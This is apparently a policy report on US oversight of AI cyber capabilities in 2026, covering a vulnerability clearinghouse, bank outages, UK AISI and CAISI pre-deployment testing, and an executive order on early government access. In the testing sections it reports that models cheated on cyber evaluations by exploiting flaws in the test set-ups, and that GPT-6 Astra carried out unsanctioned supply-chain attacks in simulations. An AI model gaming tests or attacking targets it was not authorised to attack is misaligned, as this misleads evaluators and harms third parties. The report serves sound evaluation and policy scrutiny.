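It is hard to say how well the Gold Eagle clearinghouse works. It can take in reports, but there is little public evidence that it has gotten any bank a patch sooner. CyberScoop reported that in July the White House said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive intelligence on vulnerabilities and prioritise patches, but the administration had not yet specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. CISA and the Treasury launched the sorting software in August,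 weeks after the White House had described the clearinghouse as operating. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Banks have their own reasons to hesitate before sharing vulnerabilities with Gold Eagle. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that doing so could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A report also creates a dated, written record that the bank knew about the flaw. If criminals later exploit it, customers' lawyers will ask why the bank hadn't fixed it.

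Hosting the clearinghouse is awkward for the Treasury because one of its bureaus, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), supervises national banks. A national bank that shares confidential information with the clearinghouse is therefore sharing it with its regulator's parent department. In late July, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) still listed possible regulatory use of shared information among the matters organisations should weigh before taking part.

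Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests that banking regulators may eventually mention Gold Eagle in their guidance on managing vulnerabilities. A bank that had stayed out of the voluntary programme might then have to explain why to an examiner. A clear promise that regulators won't punish banks for what they report would probably increase participation more than better software would.

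### The November outages

On Monday 16 November JPMorgan had trouble processing transactions for several hours. Some customers could not use their cash machine cards or complete transactions in branches. The bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems" and said it had no evidence of a cyberattack, according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. The bank was processing transactions normally by that evening.

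Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo, US Bank and the payment service Zelle also reported problems, which made the fault look like a failure of the whole banking system. The companies' statements suggest that the fault had a single source. Bank of America said its systems had run normally, US Bank said its systems had not been directly affected, and Zelle said it was working normally. JPMorgan said other banks noticed delays only in transactions with JPMorgan.

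For example, Zelle passes payments between accounts at different banks but doesn't hold the money, so a transfer can go through only if both banks respond. A US Bank customer paying a JPMorgan customer saw a delay, and may well have blamed US Bank or Zelle.

In an interview on *Face the Nation* on 22 November, Bessent further explained that when banks patch their security systems in response to advanced AI, "the patches may cause a glitch, which is what happened last week" (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). He named JPMorgan and compared the patch to a vaccine, which may give you a sore arm but makes you more resistant later.

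JPMorgan's statements on the day of the outage did not mention security patching. An FBI official gave Fox Business a third account, in which the disruption came from a software release that JPMorgan had rolled out earlier that Monday. Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage* reports this at third hand. All three accounts would be true if the release contained a security patch and the patch had a bug. But banks release software for many reasons, and a bug in any release could have caused the outage.

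Bessent may have known more than the bank had said in public. An unnamed person told Reuters that the Treasury and the OCC were calling banks within minutes of the incident to check that it was contained and was not an attack. But Bessent also had a reason to prefer the patching explanation. The interviewer had asked him whether Americans should worry about their banks, and a repair that went wrong is more reassuring than an unexplained failure. His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Even if he is right about the patch, these accounts don't show that an AI model found the flaw the patch was meant to fix.

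The attack on JPMorgan's suppliers became public in the same week, but the bank said it had no connection to the outage.

Whatever the cause in this case, the risk Bessent described is real. Installing a patch without testing it may break a bank's systems, but two weeks of testing leaves the flaw open while attackers can use the patch to find it. AI-discovered flaws make the choice harder because banks have more patches to test and less time before someone exploits the flaws. Officials who tell banks to patch faster should therefore expect more days like 16 November, and they could help banks prepare for them. Eurasia Review suggests that institutions rehearse the loss of a particular authentication method, agree in advance who gets the limited backup capacity, and share a channel for news about incidents. These suggestions are much more specific than any request reported from the April meeting.

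### The regulators' testimony

On 1 December the heads of three financial regulators and Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, appeared before the House Financial Services Committee. Bowman said the Fed works "very closely" with the financial sector to understand how firms use AI models to find and patch vulnerabilities, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. The article contains no figures for how many banks have access to such models or how quickly they install patches, which would show whether April's warning had much effect.

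Most of the reported testimony concerned the regulators' own computers. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said his agency was turning a "critical eye" on its public-facing portals and had hired a new chief information security officer. John Crews of the National Credit Union Administration said its cyber audits had "gone well" and that its proposed budget included substantial new spending on security. Travis Hill of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told the committee his agency was "very focused" on the changing threats.

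The committee's senior Democrat, Maxine Waters, doubted that the administration's regulators were taking the threat seriously. A week earlier, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, had disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its systems. FinCEN took systems offline and extended some filing deadlines to 30 December, but had not confirmed whether anyone stole data, according to IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026).

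The breach gives banks another reason to be careful with the Gold Eagle clearinghouse. A collection of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker, and as of July the administration had not said how it would protect one. FinCEN and Gold Eagle are separate operations, and nothing suggests that the intruder reached Gold Eagle.

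## Formal pre-deployment testing of cyber capabilities

Bessent and Powell warned bankers about Mythos Preview in April, and the bankers had to take most of what they heard on trust. CAISI and UK AISI could check such claims through pre-deployment testing, which means running a model before its release and measuring what it can do. Test results are better evidence than a briefing, but they come from a small number of attempts on simplified networks, and CAISI, the American tester, has little money and uncertain independence.

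### The testing agreements

CAISI gets unreleased models through agreements with their developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. In April of that year, it had agreed to test models jointly with its British counterpart, UK AISI. By the end of the year, UK AISI had announced two joint pre-deployment evaluations, one of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1.

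On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day. CAISI also said it had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed.

Under the terms CAISI has made public, it can test models before and after release, often in versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. These evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, for which CAISI convenes national security specialists from several agencies.

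Access after release matters because developers keep changing their models. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports stronger results for a newer version of Mythos Preview than for the one the institute had tested weeks earlier. A pre-launch test can therefore soon be out of date, even if the model's name stays the same.

Classified testing is harder to assess. NIST's page for the centre under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations. Other agencies probably lead the classified ones, and the NSA has a classified benchmark under the June executive order.

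CAISI's announcement omits most of the details needed to judge how thorough the testing is. It gives no minimum testing period. It also doesn't specify whether a developer must submit every new model, how much technical information must accompany a model, or whether the company can object to findings before CAISI shares them. The agreements are voluntary. A developer could hand over a model a few days before launch and still comply with everything CAISI has published. Testers who run out of time may miss a dangerous ability, or report one without checking how the model got its result.

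### How testers run a cyber evaluation

Testers start by choosing tasks that resemble parts of a real attack. Many are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 96 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a technical person who knows little about security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. The tasks test skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

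No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute.

Other tests go deeper into one skill. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It records how far the model gets towards a full exploit, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to running any code the attacker likes. Testers can therefore tell how close a model came even if it never reached the last stage. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the most capable models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached it on none.

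Next, testers prepare the model, which can include switching off the safeguards on its public version. UK AISI and CAISI did this for the American models in that comparison, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks to begin with.

A language model only produces text, so testers connect it to software that carries out its commands. The model reasons about what to do, issues a command, reads the result and repeats. A model that acts through tools this way is called an agent. UK AISI's agents have used Kali Linux, an operating system that includes many security tools.

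OpenAI has described the instructions for one UK AISI evaluation, which included its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions were to act as cybersecurity experts, compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. The instructions also listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope. UK AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. This makes a test more realistic, but it also lets an agent reach real systems it was not meant to attack.

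**Computing budget.** Testers limit how much text a model can process, measured in tokens (chunks of text roughly the length of a short word). UK AISI has used limits of 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at its short tasks, 50 million in some later tests of the harder ones, and 100 million for its simulated networks. In July, AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85.

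The token limit can change a test's result a lot. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the simulated network as it approached 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more. An attacker willing to spend a few hundred dollars could therefore get more out of a model than the testers did.

**Repeated runs and scoring.** A model can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, so UK AISI usually gives it five attempts at each short task and ten at a simulated network. A flag makes scoring simple, because the model either finds it or doesn't. But a model can find the flag without carrying out the intended attack, for example by exploiting a mistake in the test set-up. In July UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

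Testers therefore need to read the record of what the model did. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied agent evaluations, said that when a test asks an agent to book a flight, a check of the final booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026)).

UK AISI also converts its scores into human working time. It has timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relies on expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a time horizon, the length of task that a model would complete successfully 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with the 2.5-million-token limit.

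In February, UK AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but the tests were too easy to measure by how much. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI could not say whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Officials can still compare the trend with a developer's own forecast, such as Logan Graham's estimate of how soon rivals would match Mythos.

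The last step is to write a report of the findings, sometimes under time pressure. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model came out and updated the assessment in August. They called the results preliminary, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a company. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can measure attack skills safely. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The attacker starts with access to the network and tries to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

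*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes an attack with 32 steps grouped into nine milestones. To complete it, a model has to explore the network, exploit flaws, reverse engineer software, and steal login details and use them to move from one machine to the next. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of the test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. In May UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

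UK AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers and did not finish, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, four publicly released models had finished The Last Ones. All four were closed models, which users can reach only through the developer. The two best scores were 6 and 7 out of 10. Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average.

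Kimi K3's single success matters because Moonshot planned to release the model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't withdraw such a model or reliably keep safeguards on it. In July AISI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on its cyber tests, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones within about four months of Mythos Preview, though much less reliably. Officials relying on a limited release to allow time for patching should probably plan for months rather than a year.

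### How much ten attempts can show

With only ten attempts, a model's score could differ substantially from its true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if testers could repeat the test indefinitely. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that rate. If testers calculated an interval for each of many experiments, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

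The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples. If *p* is the share of successes, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly here. For 1 success in 10, it gives a lower end below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

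| Model | Finished The Last Ones | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap a lot. If both versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty combined attempts, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The newer version probably was better, because it also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, but the headline scores don't show by how much.

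If a model fails every test attempt at an attack, testers still can't tell officials that it is unable to carry out the attack. A model that would succeed once in ten attempts on average has about a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

Successes are more informative than failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a success proves a model has the capability, so test results give a lower bound on what the model can do. A model that finishes The Last Ones even once without cheating has shown that it can link all 32 steps without human help.

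The wide interval also matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At a success rate of 11%, a successful attack would take about nine attempts on average, and at 60% fewer than two. At $85 a run, UK AISI's figure for Opus 4.6, those attempts would cost roughly $800 and $150. Mythos Preview may cost more to run, but either sum is small for a criminal who hopes to steal a company's data. The success rate would matter much more on a network with working alarms, where each failed attempt could give the attacker away.

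These intervals reflect only the variation between repeated attempts on one network. They don't show how a model would do on a different network, and ten more runs on The Last Ones wouldn't either. UK AISI would need more ranges to measure that, and in May it had only two.

### From a simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. It has no security staff trying to stop the attack and no security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI add that the range contains an intentional attack path. A real network may not have a complete path from the attacker's starting point to the data.

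UK AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own, once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The result is therefore more relevant to the small-town hospitals and water plants that Vance worried about than to JPMorgan, but the test leaves out the first stage of an attack, getting into the network.

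Other features of the test make the models look weaker than they might be in practice. The token limit stops some runs that are still making progress, and a criminal could help the model when it gets stuck. AISI notes that a stalled run doesn't show whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task. In the second case, better software around the same model might fix the problem without a new release from the developer.

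Adding defenders would improve these tests. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that assessments probably need people who can detect and counter an attack, because simpler settings no longer challenge the models. They concede that such tests cost much more to build and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A model might score 2 out of 10 against a good team and 7 out of 10 against a tired one, so testers would have to keep the defence consistent to compare models over time. UK AISI said in April that it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

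### Tests of GPT-6 Astra

Evidence about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes mostly from tests that OpenAI ran or arranged. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, the company said that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities under its own safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

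OpenAI also worked with Irregular, an outside security lab, which published its findings in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real systems, Astra solved 86 of 226, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Treating the challenges as a random sample gives Wilson intervals of about 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol. The intervals don't overlap, so these scores are much stronger evidence of improvement than the two Mythos scores on The Last Ones.

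Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra successfully attacked browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but that Irregular did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A separate assessment led by OpenAI's experts sounds more alarming. In it, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and, within 12 hours, built a working exploit against its hardened kernel, the core of the system. The exploit was local, meaning it lets someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control over it. The two assessments used different targets, so both results can be right, but officials who saw only one would get a misleading picture.

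UK AISI's published work on Astra covers what the model does without permission rather than how skilled it is. In September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target relies on.

By late October, UK AISI had not listed a cyber-range score for Astra on its blog. A score on the range called The Last Ones might not add much, because other models had already completed it in most of their attempts. If Astra completed it in all ten attempts, officials would learn that it was good at this range but not how much harder a network it could handle.

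Relying on OpenAI's own arrangements is a weakness even if Irregular did careful work. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government body doesn't depend on the developer for income and can use classified knowledge of real attacks, though it still needs the developer to provide the model.

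### CAISI's budget and leadership

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer estimated a smaller gap. By either estimate, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, spends far less on testing their models than Britain does.

Computing is unlikely to be the main constraint. Ten runs of The Last Ones at Opus 4.6's price would cost about $850. Staff probably cost more, because people have to design the networks, check that the attack path works and read what the model did. Ranges with active defenders would need even more specialists. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

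CAISI's leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, who appears to have been Chris Fall, was new to the post when CAISI announced the May agreements and resigned after a few months. By November the head of CAISI's parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was filling in. Testing depends on developers' willingness to hand over unreleased models, and their trust is harder to win when the director keeps changing.

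The centre's purpose has changed along with its name. The Commerce Department announced the 2025 change in its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". The 2026 name, CAISSI, replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

CAISI still tests for cybersecurity risks, along with biological and chemical weapons risks. But its mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These duties could conflict, because a frank report on a dangerous American model could help a foreign government argue for the regulation that CAISI is supposed to resist.

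### The halt in publishing

CAISI published little about specific models after White House officials reportedly told it in June to stop releasing its assessments. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt. In mid-November, the latest model evaluation on NIST's list was the joint report on Kimi K3, a report first published in July. The instruction seems to have allowed exceptions, since that report came out after it.

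The centre still publishes some guidance. In October, it and two security agencies described how developers should handle incidents during training and testing (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026)). Such guidance can help a company run its tests more safely, but a bank or hospital can't learn from it what a new model can do.

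The evaluations on NIST's 2026 list that name a model cover DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, which are also Chinese. In 2024, the American and British institutes had published joint tests of American models, carried out before those models were released. By late 2026, CAISI had made more information public about Kimi K3 than about the American models that worried officials most.

There are reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed report could show attackers which methods work best, and developers might withhold models from CAISI if they expected it to publish unflattering results before a launch. But testers can publish results without revealing their methods. UK AISI, for example, reports success rates and the limits of its tests without describing the attacks in enough detail to copy.

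### Reporting to the White House

The most disputed change concerns who CAISI answers to. The Associated Press based its account of informal reporting to a White House office on two unnamed former officials. A month earlier, on 12 October, The Information had cited a White House official in reporting a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to Cairncross. The two reports may describe the same arrangement, but neither names the staff involved.

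Lutnick may have wanted the White House involved much earlier. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI six months before, which would have been around the launch of Mythos Preview.

Supporters of the arrangement argue that test results are useful only if they reach decision-makers. The White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to those decisions. This concern is reasonable, since CAISI's late test of Anthropic's technology seems to have had little effect. Findings sent straight to Cairncross would be harder to overlook. Supporters also argue that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more funding.

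Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, said that officials should explain such consequential decisions publicly. He also sees a wider push to treat model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and leaves less room for consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

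Neither report contains evidence that the White House has changed a test result. But the critics have the better argument while CAISI keeps its evaluations private, because outsiders couldn't tell if the White House had changed one. UK AISI is also part of a government, but its closeness to ministers is less of a problem because anyone can read its scores and compare them with other tests. CAISI could report to Cairncross and still publish a short summary of each evaluation, with the number of attempts, the token limit and the main weaknesses of the test.

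For now, UK AISI provides the best public check on American developers' claims about their models' cyber capabilities. That check depends on developers giving it access voluntarily, and they have been asked to withhold models from British testers.

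## The 2026 executive order on early government access

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 invites AI developers to give the government their most capable models before other outside organisations get them. CAISI already had its own agreements for testing unreleased models. Section 3 gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose director decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. The administration finished the detailed terms in August but did not publish them. As of early December, there seems to be no public confirmation that any model has gone through the process.

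### The steps in section 3

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up the process, with help from several other agencies. They start by building a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures what AI models can do in a cyberattack. They also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

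Earlier rules sorted models by how much computing was used to train them. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can estimate that number before training begins. But a short round of extra training can give a model new skills while barely changing the total, so a test of what the model can do is a better guide to danger. However, nobody can run that test until the model exists, and because the order's threshold is classified, the developer may have to ask the NSA whether its model meets it.

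The third step is therefore for the developer to approach the government, which it can do while still developing the model. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model qualifies but not why.

The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instead describes a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models". Companies could do that only if officials let employees with security clearances see the tests, which the order doesn't promise.

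If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The agencies have to set rules that protect the company's secrets and guard against theft, including by government insiders. But section 3 doesn't specify which agency runs the model, whether the developer should remove the model's safeguards first, or what officials should do with the results. It also doesn't require them to reach a verdict when the access period ends.

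Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners, the organisations that get early access to the model. Under the order, this should promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for settling disagreements about the choice.

### What the 30 days come before

The order provides for up to 30 days of government access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many reports instead describe the window as 30 days before a model's public release, including Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). IAPS, a policy institute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*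 (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describe this timing correctly.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and software makers on 1 October, so that they can find and patch flaws in their own systems, and to the public on 1 November. The 30 days run before the first of these releases, so the government could have the model from 1 September. If they ran before public release, the government's access would start on 2 October, a day after the banks and software makers got the model.

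Many of Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview weeks before its announcement, so under the order the government's 30 days would probably have begun in February.

Thirty days is probably enough to measure a model's abilities, since UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its release. It is much too short to fix the vulnerabilities a model can find, given how slowly maintainers patched the ones Mythos found. Officials can use the month to learn what the model can do and decide whom to warn, but most of the patching would have to happen while trusted partners have the model.

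The order also doesn't make clear which date the 30 days count back from if a developer plans to release a model straight to the public. "Up to 30 days" could also mean two days. De Mooy points out that the order doesn't define when the clock starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out. She proposes a fixed maximum, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific law to stop it.

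### How voluntary it is

Section 3 ends with a clause saying that it doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

The clause begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only what officials can do under section 3 and doesn't stop them from using other laws against a model. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. This did not breach the clause, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer a model would have known about it.

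Critics with different politics have concluded that the order's framework is not truly voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order was creating an involuntary preapproval system. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, although it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Both arguments depend less on the text of section 3 than on what officials did to Anthropic and whether other companies now believe they can refuse.

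Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, raised a separate objection on the day of the signing. He wrote that developers can decline to hand over a model, but "You can't decline the label", because the NSA applies it through a test that developers can't see or contest. This is true of a model already on sale, which the NSA can test like any other customer. The objection is weaker before release, because the NSA can't test a model it doesn't have. A developer that declines might avoid the label until launch, and officials would lose the early access that the order was meant to give them.

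A developer that thinks the NSA is wrong cannot appeal under the order, which states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. De Mooy wants developers to get a written explanation, redacted for national security, and to be able to appeal to a different part of government.

### From 90 days to 30

The order began as a more limited idea. In early May, officials were considering having the Pentagon test the AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). This would have protected governments as customers, but developers could still have released other models to the public untested.

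Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should do the testing, and adds that the plans seemed to favour the spy agencies. In the final order, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is one of the bodies the others must consult.

Officials also dropped a plan to make the vetting mandatory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft included this requirement, and that officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the planned order in the spring. A later version reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model.

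Breaking Defense reports that Trump called off the signing of that version on 21 May, hours before the planned ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", without saying which, and that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks had reportedly led the opposition to the draft. When Trump signed the new version on 2 June, Sacks called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases.

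The government's month of access avoids delaying the developer only if it overlaps with work the developer would be doing anyway. A company often has weeks of its own testing left when a model is nearly finished, and officials could test at the same time. But if officials insist on testing the final version, or if the company would otherwise give the model to partners straight away, the review could delay the company by up to a month. A 90-day window would have been much harder to fit around the developer's own testing. It would have given officials more time to prepare, but the version they had would have become more outdated, since developers can improve a model substantially within weeks.

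### The August framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official said the framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

Officials went over the document with companies the next day. According to Forlini's sources, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended. She describes the document as a draft and could not establish whether it was final, so it may still have been open to changes even though the official said it was complete.

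According to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Companies that had not been invited did not know what it contained. It was also unclear which organisations could become trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment on this, and the British government did not respond.

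The order sets out what the framework should cover, such as confidentiality and access rules, but not how strict the rules are. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that, on the day of the meeting, the White House told major developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models. According to Semafor, Politico cited unnamed people as saying that the vetting would focus only on top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software.

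There is a reasonable case for this limit. NSA specialists have limited time, Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer their models, and anyone can test an open-weight model once it is public. Open-weight models also trail closed ones by only months on UK AISI's cyber tests, so reviewing the best closed models should give officials some idea of what open-weight models will be able to do later.

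But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model once it is published, so only a test before release could change the decision to publish it. The exemption is also awkward because the administration wants such models to spread. On the same day, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in Las Vegas that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth". He argued that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, and called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and officials exchange information. Officials could invite the developers of American open-weight models to take part in such a structure.

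In the best-known early examples, companies worked with the government before the framework was ready. OpenAI did so on GPT-5.6 before its July launch, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. These examples show that companies would share models with the government, but not that the new process works.

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted "access to all the models" and was having many conversations with developers. He did not name any companies or say whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running or that companies had begun to supply models through it. "Access" could also mean buying a subscription to a model already on sale.

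CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then the administration had a second voluntary scheme, a one-page accord that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside audits. Trump called it "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the accord, an auditor hired by the company checks its controls, while the June order has the government assess the model itself.

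Officials met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on deadlines for carrying out the accord. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the June framework. The framework may have been operating without publicity, but the administration was putting its public effort into the accord.

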